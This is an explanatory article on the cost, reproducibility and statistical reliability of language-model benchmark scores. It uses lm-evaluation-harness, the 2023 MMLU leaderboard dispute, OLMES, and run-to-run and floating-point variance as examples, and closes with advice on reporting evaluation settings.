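NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* page lists speed as a benefit of the method, because the model doesn't generate text. This is true for a single question, but with batching, the short-answer version of GSM8K takes less time than MMLU, which has ten times as many questions. Generation takes far more compute when the responses are long or the task repeats each question.

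If the model fits on one processor, the harness can load a copy on each of several processors and divide the questions between them. Eight processors finish nearly eight times as fast, but the total computation stays the same.

### Which tests do developers run during training?

Developers test a model repeatedly during training, so even small increases in test time add up. Qian and colleagues studied 26 models at 11 checkpoints each, so ten extra minutes per test would have added almost 48 hours.

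Log-likelihood tasks are a natural choice for this work. The LM Evaluation Harness page on model classes recommends that task authors use them over other requests "whenever possible". *Check The Scoreboard* describes multiple-choice benchmarks as a cheaper substitute for user feedback when researchers make training decisions.

Developers can also test mathematics this way. The OLMo training code has a task that measures the bits per byte of a correct written solution. The model processes the solution in one pass instead of generating its own. This shows whether the model assigns higher probability to correct solutions as training goes on, but not whether it could generate one.

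Small mistakes in such code can make evaluations much slower. In 2025, a colleague of davidheineman noticed that these evaluations had become four times slower. The code was repeating the evaluation for every token of a continuation and then discarding all but one of the results. In a test of the fix, the running time fell from 56.1 to 14.8 seconds, and the scores stayed the same.

Researchers also save computation by running only part of a benchmark. The harness's `--limit` option caps the number of questions per task, and Biderman and colleagues intend it for trial runs. MMLU counts as 57 tasks, so `--limit 100` still runs up to 5,700 questions. The option takes the first questions in the dataset, which may not be typical if the dataset is sorted by topic or difficulty. A smaller sample also makes the score less certain.

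*Check The Scoreboard* used samples of 1,000 questions for its main results, but still left out OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Cohere's Command-R+ on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, because those models take a week to run on it.

The harness can store the model's responses in a database, so a run that crashes can resume without repeating finished requests. It skips this database for sampled responses, because reusing a stored answer would defeat the purpose of sampling again. The 64-response version of GSM8K would therefore start from the beginning after a crash. Version 0.4.2 added a separate cache for the prompts that the harness builds, which shortens startup but doesn't reduce the model's computation.

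Trying a different extraction pattern on responses saved with `--log_samples` doesn't require the model at all and takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

### Who can afford to check a score?

Commercial services usually charge by the token, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. At invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, one run of GSM8K with 300-token responses costs about $3. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per response, the run costs $67, and with 64 such responses per question, it costs about $4,300.

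The lm-evaluation-harness guide to API models lists a setting, `num_concurrent`, for the number of simultaneous requests. Raising it shortens the wait but doesn't lower this bill, because the user pays for the same number of tokens even if the service batches the requests on its own hardware.

A small benchmark can also take a lot of compute, because reducing the noise in its scores means running it several times. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 164 questions, and Biderman and colleagues warn that small gains on it may disappear when someone samples new answers at the same temperature.

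These costs fall most heavily on independent researchers. Biderman and colleagues point out that these researchers' assessments would be the most credible, because they have no stake in the result. A developer can run an expensive test on its own hardware and publish the score, but an outsider who wants to check it may be able to afford only one response per question, or a fraction of the questions.

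## Why do published scores for the same model and benchmark disagree?

Two published scores for the same model and benchmark can differ by 15 points or more, often without a mistake in either. Different teams ran the same questions in different ways and reported the results under the same name.

### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023 Hugging Face used the harness to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the investigation that followed.

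Meta had adapted the original code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, which worked differently from the harness. Stanford University's evaluation library, HELM, had a third version. All three put five solved examples before each question, but the rest of the procedure differed:

| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | yes | yes | no |
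| "Question:" before the question | no | yes | yes |
| "Choices:" before the list | no | no | yes |
| What the code compares | The probabilities of the four letters | The text the model writes and the correct letter | The probabilities of the four full answers |

The original code gives a point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, even if some other word is more probable than any of them. In Hugging Face's example, a biology question, the model's most likely next word is "Zygote". HELM gives no point in that case, because the model has to write the letter itself.

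Hugging Face ran eight base models through all three versions. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
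| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 8 points with the original code and trailed it by 4 with the harness. The weakest models scored higher with the harness. Falcon-7B, for example, went from chance level with the original code to 10 points above chance.

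Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, although their prompts differ and the original code compares probabilities while HELM checks generated text. With five examples in the prompt, these base models evidently generated an answer letter most of the time. The large gaps appear only when the scoring code compares full answers, so that choice probably mattered much more than the wording of the prompt.

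Hugging Face considered using the version with the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It said this was the original code, but in its own table HELM's average is slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also warned that the original method may help weak models too much by ruling out every response except the four letters, and that it needs probabilities that many commercial services don't return.

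### What did the old harness compare?

Two accounts of the old harness code conflict. According to Hugging Face, the harness scored the letter together with the answer text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, write that versions before 0.4.0 scored the answer text alone, the hybrid format described earlier.

The scores fit the developers' account better. Suppose the harness had scored the letter and the text together. The log-likelihood of each answer would then have been

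$$\log P(\text{letter}) + \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{letter})$$

Once the letter is fixed, a capable model can copy the answer text from the list in the prompt, so the second term is close to zero for every choice. The letter would then decide most questions, and scores should have been close to those from comparing letters alone. But LLaMA-65B scored 48.8%, compared with 63.6% with the original code, while Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B rose from close to chance to 35.0% and 33.3%.

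This is indirect evidence, but anyone who wants to reproduce a leaderboard score from early 2023 should try the answer text alone first.

### How the harness changed

A contributor with the username ollmer rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code, so that it compared the four answer letters and produced scores similar to the original's. Hugging Face then began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. MMLU scores from before and after the rewrite are not comparable, even though both come from the harness and the same leaderboard.

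A bug also affected the LLaMA models' scores. In a discussion on the leaderboard's site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a participant pointed out that the leaderboard was running harness code with a tokenization fault, and estimated that later code would raise the scores of all LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average. The list of changes that Sutawika and colleagues published with version 0.4.0 includes a fix for LLaMA tokenization and, as a separate entry, the rule described earlier that moves spaces from the end of the context to the start of the continuation.

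The leaderboard ran the harness from a particular commit, a saved state of the code that can fall between two releases. A reader could not have told from a release number alone whether a score came from before or after either change.

### One benchmark in six publications

MMLU at least had official code that most people meant to follow. ARC has none for models that continue text, and its published scores vary just as widely. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected scores on ARC-Challenge from six publications and added their own. These are the results for four base models from 2023 and 2024, in percent:

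| Where the score appeared | Format | Solved examples | Correction | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | cloze | 25 | characters | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | cloze | 0 | characters | 45.9 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | cloze? | 0 | ? | 43.2 | 48.8 | 55.5 | – |
| Falcon paper | cloze | 0 | characters? | 45.9 | 49.4 | 54.9 | – |
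| OLMo paper | cloze | 0 | mutual information | 48.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | lettered | 25 | none | 53.7 | 67.6 | – | 78.6 |
| OLMES | better of the two | 5 | mutual information for cloze | 54.2 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The question marks are from Gu and colleagues. They stand for a method that the publication doesn't document or that varies between its models.

Llama-3-8B has two scores called "25-shot ARC-Challenge", and they differ by 18 points because one uses the cloze format and the other uses lettered answer choices. The format also affects comparisons between models. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B score about the same on the leaderboard, but Llama-3-8B is 11 points ahead on the model card.

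When a report omits the prompt format, readers have to guess it from the scores. Biderman and colleagues tried several prompts on ARC-Challenge and found that only the lettered one gave scores consistent with those Mistral AI published for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B. They concluded that Mistral AI and Meta use the lettered format for ARC without documenting it. This seems to be wrong for the Mistral 7B paper, because its score of 55.5% is much closer to the 50.1% that Biderman and colleagues measured with the cloze format than to the 72.4% they measured with the lettered one.

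### How much does each choice change a score?

The earlier comparison of cloze and lettered prompts showed that the format alone can move a score by more than 20 points. In the cloze format, the correction for length or common phrases can matter almost as much. Gu and colleagues applied four rules to the same 15 base models, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Benchmark | No correction | Per character | Per token | Mutual information |
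|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 61.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, scoring by mutual information adds 21 points to the raw score. On HellaSwag it adds only 4, while dividing by the number of characters adds 17. No scoring rule is best on every benchmark, so a wide range of scores is possible when a report describes the method only as "cloze".

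The BoolQ row shows that the highest-scoring rule isn't always the best choice. Dividing by characters scores slightly higher there only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". Gu and colleagues rejected that rule for this reason and recommend the raw log-likelihoods.

They also disagree with the harness's developers about dividing by token count. They argue that a correction only has to rank the choices for one model at a time, so it doesn't matter that token counts differ between models. That is true of the ranking, but two models that agree on the probability of every string can still get different scores, as in the earlier animal example. In the paper's data, the two rules differ by at most 2.3 points on average.

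Scores can differ because the prompts contain different numbers of solved examples. The Open LLM Leaderboard and the Llama 2 paper both used the cloze format and normalized by answer length in characters, but the leaderboard put 25 examples in the prompt and the paper used none. The leaderboard's scores are 7 points higher for Llama-2-7B and 10 points higher for Llama-2-13B, though other differences in the code may account for part of the gap. Going from 5 examples to 25 probably matters much less, since Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit beyond five.

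Scores can also depend on which examples appear in the prompt and in what order. Hugging Face points out that evaluation code may present the same five MMLU examples in a different order, but it did not measure the effect. Gu and colleagues chose their examples by hand to balance the correct letters, since four A's and one B might teach a model to answer A.

Small differences in the prompt can change a score. Gu and colleagues ran five models on three benchmarks with a standard prompt and three variants. One variant replaced "A." with "A)", added a blank line and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". Another replaced three of the five solved examples, and the third did both. The largest difference they report is 1.4 points, but this is between the standard prompt's score and the average of all four versions. Individual versions differ by more, as when Pythia-1B scored 40.4% on OpenBookQA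 with the standard prompt and 37.6% with both sets of changes.

Those were all natural prompts with well-chosen examples. With less careful choices, the range is far wider. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues that reports differences of up to 80% on a single task from changing the formatting and examples.

The type of processor and the batch size slightly change the rounding in a model's calculations. This can change the model's answer when two choices are almost tied.

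### Averaging over questions or over subjects

MMLU has 57 subjects of very different sizes, and there are two ways to combine them. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ questions and the model's accuracy on it is $a_s$, the averages are

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_s n_s a_s}{\sum_s n_s} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_s a_s$$

The micro average weights every question equally, and the macro average weights every subject equally. Professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 questions, so it makes up 11% of the micro average but less than 2% of the macro average.

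Suppose a benchmark has two subjects, and a model gets 40% of 1,500 law questions and 80% of 100 geography questions right. The micro average is 680 out of 1,600, or 42.5%, while the macro average is 60%.

Biderman and colleagues consider the micro average correct because MMLU's official script uses it, and they write that the choice of average changes results by several percentage points. Gu and colleagues prefer the macro average, which Meta used for Llama 3, because it better represents the range of subjects. They measured a smaller effect. Across 15 models in the lettered format, the macro average was up to 1.6 points higher, and in the cloze format the two averages differed by at most half a point.

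Even 1.6 points can change how a close comparison looks. In the lettered format, Llama-2-13B leads OLMo-7B-0424, which Ai2 released in April 2024, by 1.4 points on the macro average and 2.7 on the micro average. Reports often don't say which average they use, and readers can work it out only if the report lists the score for each subject.

### A different method under the same name

Scores also disagree when reports use different methods of prompting and sampling. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which maintains HELM, compares the center's own MMLU scores with those published by developers. It notes that Google's Gemini Ultra has an MMLU score of 90.04% or 83.7%, depending on the method. For the higher score, Google sampled 32 responses with written reasoning for each question. The lower score comes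 from the usual prompt with five examples.

Outside researchers who try to reproduce a published score can also get a lower one. Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro, but other researchers got 65.22% when they reran the evaluation.

To address this, CRFM gave every model the same prompts and the same five examples per subject, and published all the prompts and predictions. It had to use a different prompt for Claude. Identical prompts remove one source of disagreement, but they can penalise a model that responds to them in an unexpected format.

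### Copied scores

Many model reports include scores that their developers didn't measure themselves. When Meta published LLaMA in 2023, it compared the model with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Neither was publicly available, so Meta had to copy their scores from Google's and DeepMind's reports. Biderman and colleagues use this as an example of a general problem, and Meta's paper gives more detail about its methods than most.

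On ARC-Challenge, the Falcon paper's scores for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are identical to those in the Llama 2 paper, which suggests that the Falcon team copied them. If so, the Falcon paper's table mixes the team's own measurements with Meta's.

Comparing scores copied from different publications can make a small gap between models look large. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B's developer reported 78.6% and Mistral-7B's developer reported 55.5%. When Gu and colleagues tested both models in the same way, Llama-3-8B scored 79.3% and Mistral-7B scored 78.6%.

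A report may describe its procedure only by citing an earlier paper, whose description may be incomplete. Biderman and colleagues note that many such citations lead back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI described most of its procedure carefully but released no code. An appendix to the paper is still one of the few places that explain how to score multiple-choice answers by log-likelihood, but it doesn't cover the changes that later teams made.

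### OLMES, a proposed standard

Gu and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, designed OLMES (Open Language Model Evaluation Standard) to remove this ambiguity. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks and fixes the following:

- the exact prompt, with "Question:" and "Answer:" in most tasks
- five solved examples for each benchmark, chosen by hand from its training questions
- the questions to use, with a fixed random sample of 1,000 for most of the larger benchmarks
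- the correction for cloze scores, such as mutual information for ARC-Challenge and characters for HellaSwag
- the macro average for MMLU
- a limit of 2,048 tokens per input

OLMES also requires testing each model in both the cloze and the lettered format and using the better score. This lets one standard cover both small models that can't answer by letter and large ones that can. Ai2's OLMo-7B-0424 began to handle the lettered version of MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens of training. Before that, only its cloze score showed progress.

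Taking the better score has a cost, because the format can change between two rows of the same table. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B's OLMES score comes from the cloze format and Llama-2-13B's from the lettered one:

| Format | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 54.2 | 56.2 | 2.0 |
| Lettered | 52.6 | 67.3 | 14.7 |
| OLMES (better of the two) | 54.2 | 67.3 | 13.1 |

Most of the 13-point gap exists because the larger model is better at lettered questions. Gu and colleagues mark every lettered score with a symbol, so readers can at least see where the format changes.

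OLMES and the harness also count characters differently. OLMES includes the space before an answer, while the harness's code leaves it out. A score that divides by the number of characters can therefore differ slightly, even with the same prompt and model.

Ai2 has since built an evaluation library around the OLMES standard and uses it for its own OLMo models. In this library, a task name such as `arc_challenge::olmes` selects the standard. OLMES has not become the common standard that Gu and colleagues hoped for. Other developers still choose their own settings, and the original standard covers only multiple-choice questions for base models, while most recent releases focus on models that reason and write their answers.

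### When a leaderboard becomes a target

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a standard in practice because it ran thousands of models with the same code. EleutherAI advertises the harness as the leaderboard's backend. A high rank was one of the few ways for a small developer to get noticed, so much of the open-weight community came to judge models by the leaderboard's benchmarks and prompts.

Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned their models to match the leaderboard's format, including details such as the separator tokens (the strings between parts of the prompt) in a particular version of the harness. This can raise a model's score without teaching it anything about the subject. The GPT-NeoX-20B results suggest that training on the format alone could add many points.

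Hugging Face kept the leaderboard's code unchanged for long periods, even with known faults such as the colon rule in GSM8K, so developers could tune their models to it. Changing the code would have made tuning harder, but old and new scores would no longer have been comparable. Any widely used standard has this trade-off, and OLMES would too if enough people competed on it.

In mid-2024, Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's original benchmarks with harder ones, including MMLU-Pro and the most difficult problems from MATH. The package page *lm-eval 0.4.12* dates the matching harness tasks to July 2024 and lists them under the group name `leaderboard`, so anyone could run them. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. Its scores are still useful for comparing older models, as long as the scores come from the same version of the leaderboard.

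### Recent model releases

Without a central leaderboard, readers depend more on the scores developers publish for their own models. Biderman and colleagues describe these scores as advertisements, because companies need them to attract customers and justify very large investments. This pressures developers to choose favourable benchmarks and prompts.

EleutherAI says dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use the harness internally, but this doesn't establish which code produced a particular published score. Practice varies among the reports discussed earlier. For example, the 2025 LFM2 report and the 2026 EngGPT2 comparison grade GSM8K answers by different rules, so any difference between their scores may reflect the grading as well as the models.

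Scores can diverge in more ways when the model writes out its answer. Moroni, Gioffré and colleagues (2025) cite recent studies in which several factors significantly changed multiple-choice scores, especially when the model wrote free text before choosing. Each team may write its own rule for extracting the choice from that text.

Even the same task in the same library can give different results. In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the harness's `leaderboard_math_hard` task on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model from NVIDIA, and could not reproduce its score on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The user had installed the latest harness code, which may have differed from the version Hugging Face ran. The user also left out `--apply_chat_template`, so the harness gave an instruction-tuned model a plain text prompt. Either difference could change the score.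 The results table listed the task group's version as "N/A", so it didn't help identify the cause.

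## What must match before two scores can be compared?

The harness version and the chat template, which may explain the AceMath mismatch, are two of ten settings that must match before anyone can compare two scores on the same questions:

| Setting | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Harness version | Releases change prompts, backends and scoring code |
| Task name and task version | They select the dataset, the prompt and the scoring rule |
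| Output type | Scoring a letter, scoring an answer's text and grading written text are different tests |
| Metric | `acc` and `acc_norm` can pick different choices from the same log-likelihoods |
| Number of solved examples | Examples teach the model the answer format |
| Chat template | It changes the prompt and the text just before the answer |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, stop strings and the token limit affect what the model writes |
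| Filters | They select the part of the response that counts as the answer |
| Backend | Backends can differ in how they cut long prompts and batch requests |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first |

Some settings can't be identical across models. Every chat model has its own template, so a fair comparison uses either each model's template or no template for any model.

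It is harder to say whether decoding settings must match. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Changing only the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model and using it for all tasks. This is fair if developers choose the temperature using questions outside the test, because some of the gain from picking the best of eleven temperatures on the test itself is luck.

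### Why one version number is not enough

A task's version number covers changes to the task itself, but a change elsewhere in the library can also affect the score. Sutawika and colleagues list several fixes of both kinds in version 0.4.12:

- On GPQA, earlier code corrupted answers that contained brackets, including mathematical expressions.
- On RACE, a reading test, the prompt dropped the body of the question.
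- On MMLU-Pro with a chat template, the answers to the solved examples appeared in the user's messages instead of the model's replies.
- The vLLM backend no longer applies a task's stop strings to reasoning models, whose reasoning they could cut short.

The vLLM fix changes no task file, so a task version can't reflect it. A report therefore needs both the task version and the harness release number, or the exact commit if the code falls between two releases.

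Inspect Evals, the benchmark collection that accompanies the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect library, has a more informative versioning system. Each version has a number and a letter, such as "3-A". According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a change in the number means that new scores may not be comparable with old ones. The letter tracks changes to the task's interface.

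### What the harness records

In the 0.5 code on the LM Evaluation Harness page about entry points, the harness saves the scores and task configurations along with the model's name and arguments, the batch size, the device, any limit on the number of questions, the generation settings and four random seeds. It also saves the code commit, the date, and details of the software environment and the tokenizer.

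According to the release notes by Sutawika and colleagues, the per-question log from `--log_samples` also contains the prompt and, since version 0.4.7, the metrics and the filter. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* says this option is off by default on the command line and needs an output folder. `--show_config` prints the full task configuration, and `--write_out` prints the first few prompts, so a user can check them before a long run.

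The prompts are worth checking because the summary can be misleading. According to the LM Evaluation Harness configuration reference, a task author can override the displayed number of solved examples with a field under `metadata`. Version 0.5 warns users who forget the chat template only if the model's arguments contain "inst" or "chat". Qwen3-8B is a chat model whose name contains neither, so its users get no warning.

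Some facts are out of the harness's reach:

- The argument `revision=main` loads the newest weights in a model's repository, so the same argument can load a different model next month.
- A commit identifies saved code and doesn't include edits that the user hasn't committed.
- A commercial service may change a model without notice, and Biderman and colleagues warn that the model behind an interface may not match the published one.
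- No log of a single run shows how many prompts the developer tried before it, or whether the test questions were in the training data.

### How large a gap can chance explain?

The harness prints a standard error next to most scores. For a mean over $n$ questions whose marks have a sample standard deviation $s$, it uses the same formula as for accuracy on LAMBADA. For an accuracy $p$, this comes to almost exactly

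$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For every other way of combining marks, such as perplexity, F1 or BLEU, the LM Evaluation Harness metrics code uses the bootstrap method described earlier, with 100,000 resamples by default.

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions. Suppose model A gets 703 right (60%) and model B gets 715 right (61%). Each score has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

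$$\sqrt{1.4^2 + 1.4^2} = 2.0 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so B's lead of 1 point could be anything from −3 to +5.

The errors aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and the difference hardly changes. A paired comparison takes this into account by comparing the models question by question:

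| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 650 | 53 |
| **A wrong** | 65 | 404 |

Only the 118 questions that exactly one model got right, about 10% of the total, affect the difference. Give each question +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the gap $\Delta$, here 0.01. If $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one model got right, the standard error of the gap is

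$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.0001}{1172}} = 0.9 \text{ points}$$

Pairing cuts the standard error by more than half, but the interval still runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points, so the data don't show that B is better. If the models were equally good, the 118 questions would split at least as unevenly as 65 to 53 about three times in ten.

The two accuracies don't determine $d$. With 703 and 715 correct answers, it could be anywhere from 1%, if B got everything right that A did plus 12 more questions, to 79%. The paired standard error would be 0.3 points at the low end and 2.6 at the high end, so the same two scores could come from a clear lead or from noise. The per-question logs record which questions each model got right, so $d$ can be calculated from them.

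More questions would also help. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, it takes about 3,800 questions for a one-point lead to reach the usual 95% threshold. Without pairing, it takes about 18,400, which is more than MMLU has.

Inspect Evals suggests treating differences within about two standard errors as noise. Applying this to the standard error of a single ARC-Challenge score gives a threshold of 2.9 points, but the threshold should be 4.0 points for an unpaired comparison and 1.8 for the paired comparison above.

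The printed standard error estimates only how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. It doesn't show how much the score would change if the same model answered the same questions again. Biderman and colleagues point out that variation between prompts, or between copies of a model trained with different random seeds, needs a separate calculation.

### How much do scores vary between runs?

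When the software samples a model's responses, a new random seed produces different text, which can change the score. The effect is largest on small benchmarks such as AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, where one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

For example, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results from running Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds and taking eight responses per problem each time. Average accuracies on HMMT 2025, a student competition organised by Harvard and MIT, were 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1%. Averaged over four competitions, the scores were much closer, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. Pass@8 on HMMT varied more than average accuracy, ranging from 33.3% to 50.0%.

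Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between single runs. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard deviation on a 30-problem test such as AIME 2024 can't exceed 9.1 points, so 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. In their main results, which use ten runs per model, most standard deviations are 3 to 8 points on AIME 2024, and many are below 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

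They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.6. But more runs can't make up for having only 30 problems, because a different model might score higher on another 30.

Repeated runs can overturn a published result. The developers of Open-RS, a family of small reasoning models from 2025, reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models repeatedly and found no significant improvement. In their tests on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7%, and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

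### Why greedy decoding can give different answers

Repeating a greedy run may not produce the same text, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in that order gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first, then 0.0027, gives exactly 1. The batch size, the type of processor and the number of processors can all change the order.

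Such an error matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two responses differed from that token on. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, so it has many chances to reach such a tie.

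They tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 runs, in percentage points. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits:

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
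| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

For the first model on AIME 2024, changing the hardware and batch size had about as much effect as a new random seed could have. Its response length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

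FP32 nearly removes the variation but needs twice the memory for the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. They recommend FP32 for a single greedy run and otherwise prefer several sampled runs with error bars.

These results qualify Biderman and colleagues' claim that readers can be confident of getting the same results if they rerun the same version of the harness. This is reasonable for log-likelihood tasks, where rounding matters only in near-ties, but using the same version isn't enough for long generated answers.

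Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. Scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These runs used sampling, so part of the difference is noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points and each of five identical clusters averages ten runs, the highest and lowest averages would still differ by about 4 points.

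To test the evaluation software, one study ran two models in two other libraries, lighteval and evalchemy, which can differ in prompts, inference engines and answer extraction. One model scored 26.6% in both. The other, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. Each score is an average of only three runs, so chance could explain this gap.

Users of commercial services can't control these conditions. A service puts requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. It also describes software that gives identical results whatever the batch, but the service's operator has to install it.

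Some developers now publish how much their scores vary between runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls single-run accuracy on AIME 2025 questionable and shows how scores are distributed over repeated runs. It warns that even two sets of five runs can look different.

### Checking two published scores

A small standard error is no evidence that two scores are comparable. The developers' ARC-Challenge scores for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, discussed in the previous section, differ by 23 points, or 12 times the standard error of the gap. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large, but different settings can, since the gap almost disappeared when Gu and colleagues tested both models in the same way. The developers' scores alone show that both models do far better than guessing, but not which is better.

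Scores for reasoning models have similar problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers used for AIME 2024. The S1.1-7B developers used the harness at temperature 0, while the Open-RS developers used lighteval at temperature 0.6 and averaged 32 responses per problem. Both allowed 32,768 tokens. A difference between the two published scores could therefore come from the software or the temperature as well as the models.

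With the same software and ten runs each, the results were:

| Benchmark | S1.1-7B | Open-RS1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 28.9 ± 6.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |

The ± values are standard deviations between runs. On the 2024 problems, Open-RS1's 10-point lead is more than four times the standard error from run-to-run variation, so it is real for those 30 problems. The lead disappears on the 2025 problems. A reader who saw only the first row might conclude that Open-RS1 is much better at competition mathematics.

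### What should a report include?

A complete entry for one score takes only a few lines. This one is invented:

```
Model:     example-8b-instruct, revision 4f2c9e1
Software:  lm-eval 0.4.13, vLLM backend, BF16, batch size 32, one A100
Task:      gsm8k, version 3, generate_until, 5 examples, chat template on
Decoding:  temperature 0.6, top_p 0.95, at most 4,096 tokens
Scoring:   exact_match with flexible-extract
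Result:    88.1%, average of 10 runs
           standard deviation between runs 0.6, standard error over questions 0.8
Logs:      link to prompts and responses
```

The `top_p` setting restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, here those that together account for 95% of the probability.

Biderman and colleagues advise developers to publish their full evaluation code, with a link to the exact commit. Publishing only the prompts is better than nothing, but prompts printed in papers are often wrong or tidied up for readers. Developers should use the same prompts for every model unless they have a good reason not to, and disclose how much work they put into improving those prompts.

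They also advise publishing the model's outputs. Other researchers can then try a different metric or run a paired test without paying to run the model again, and the outputs remain available if a company withdraws the model. They estimate that at least hundreds of studies became impossible to reproduce when OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024.

The harness can upload its logs to the Hugging Face Hub at the end of a run. These logs contain the test questions, which could end up in the training data of later models. Users can restrict access to the uploaded logs, but this makes them harder for other researchers to use.

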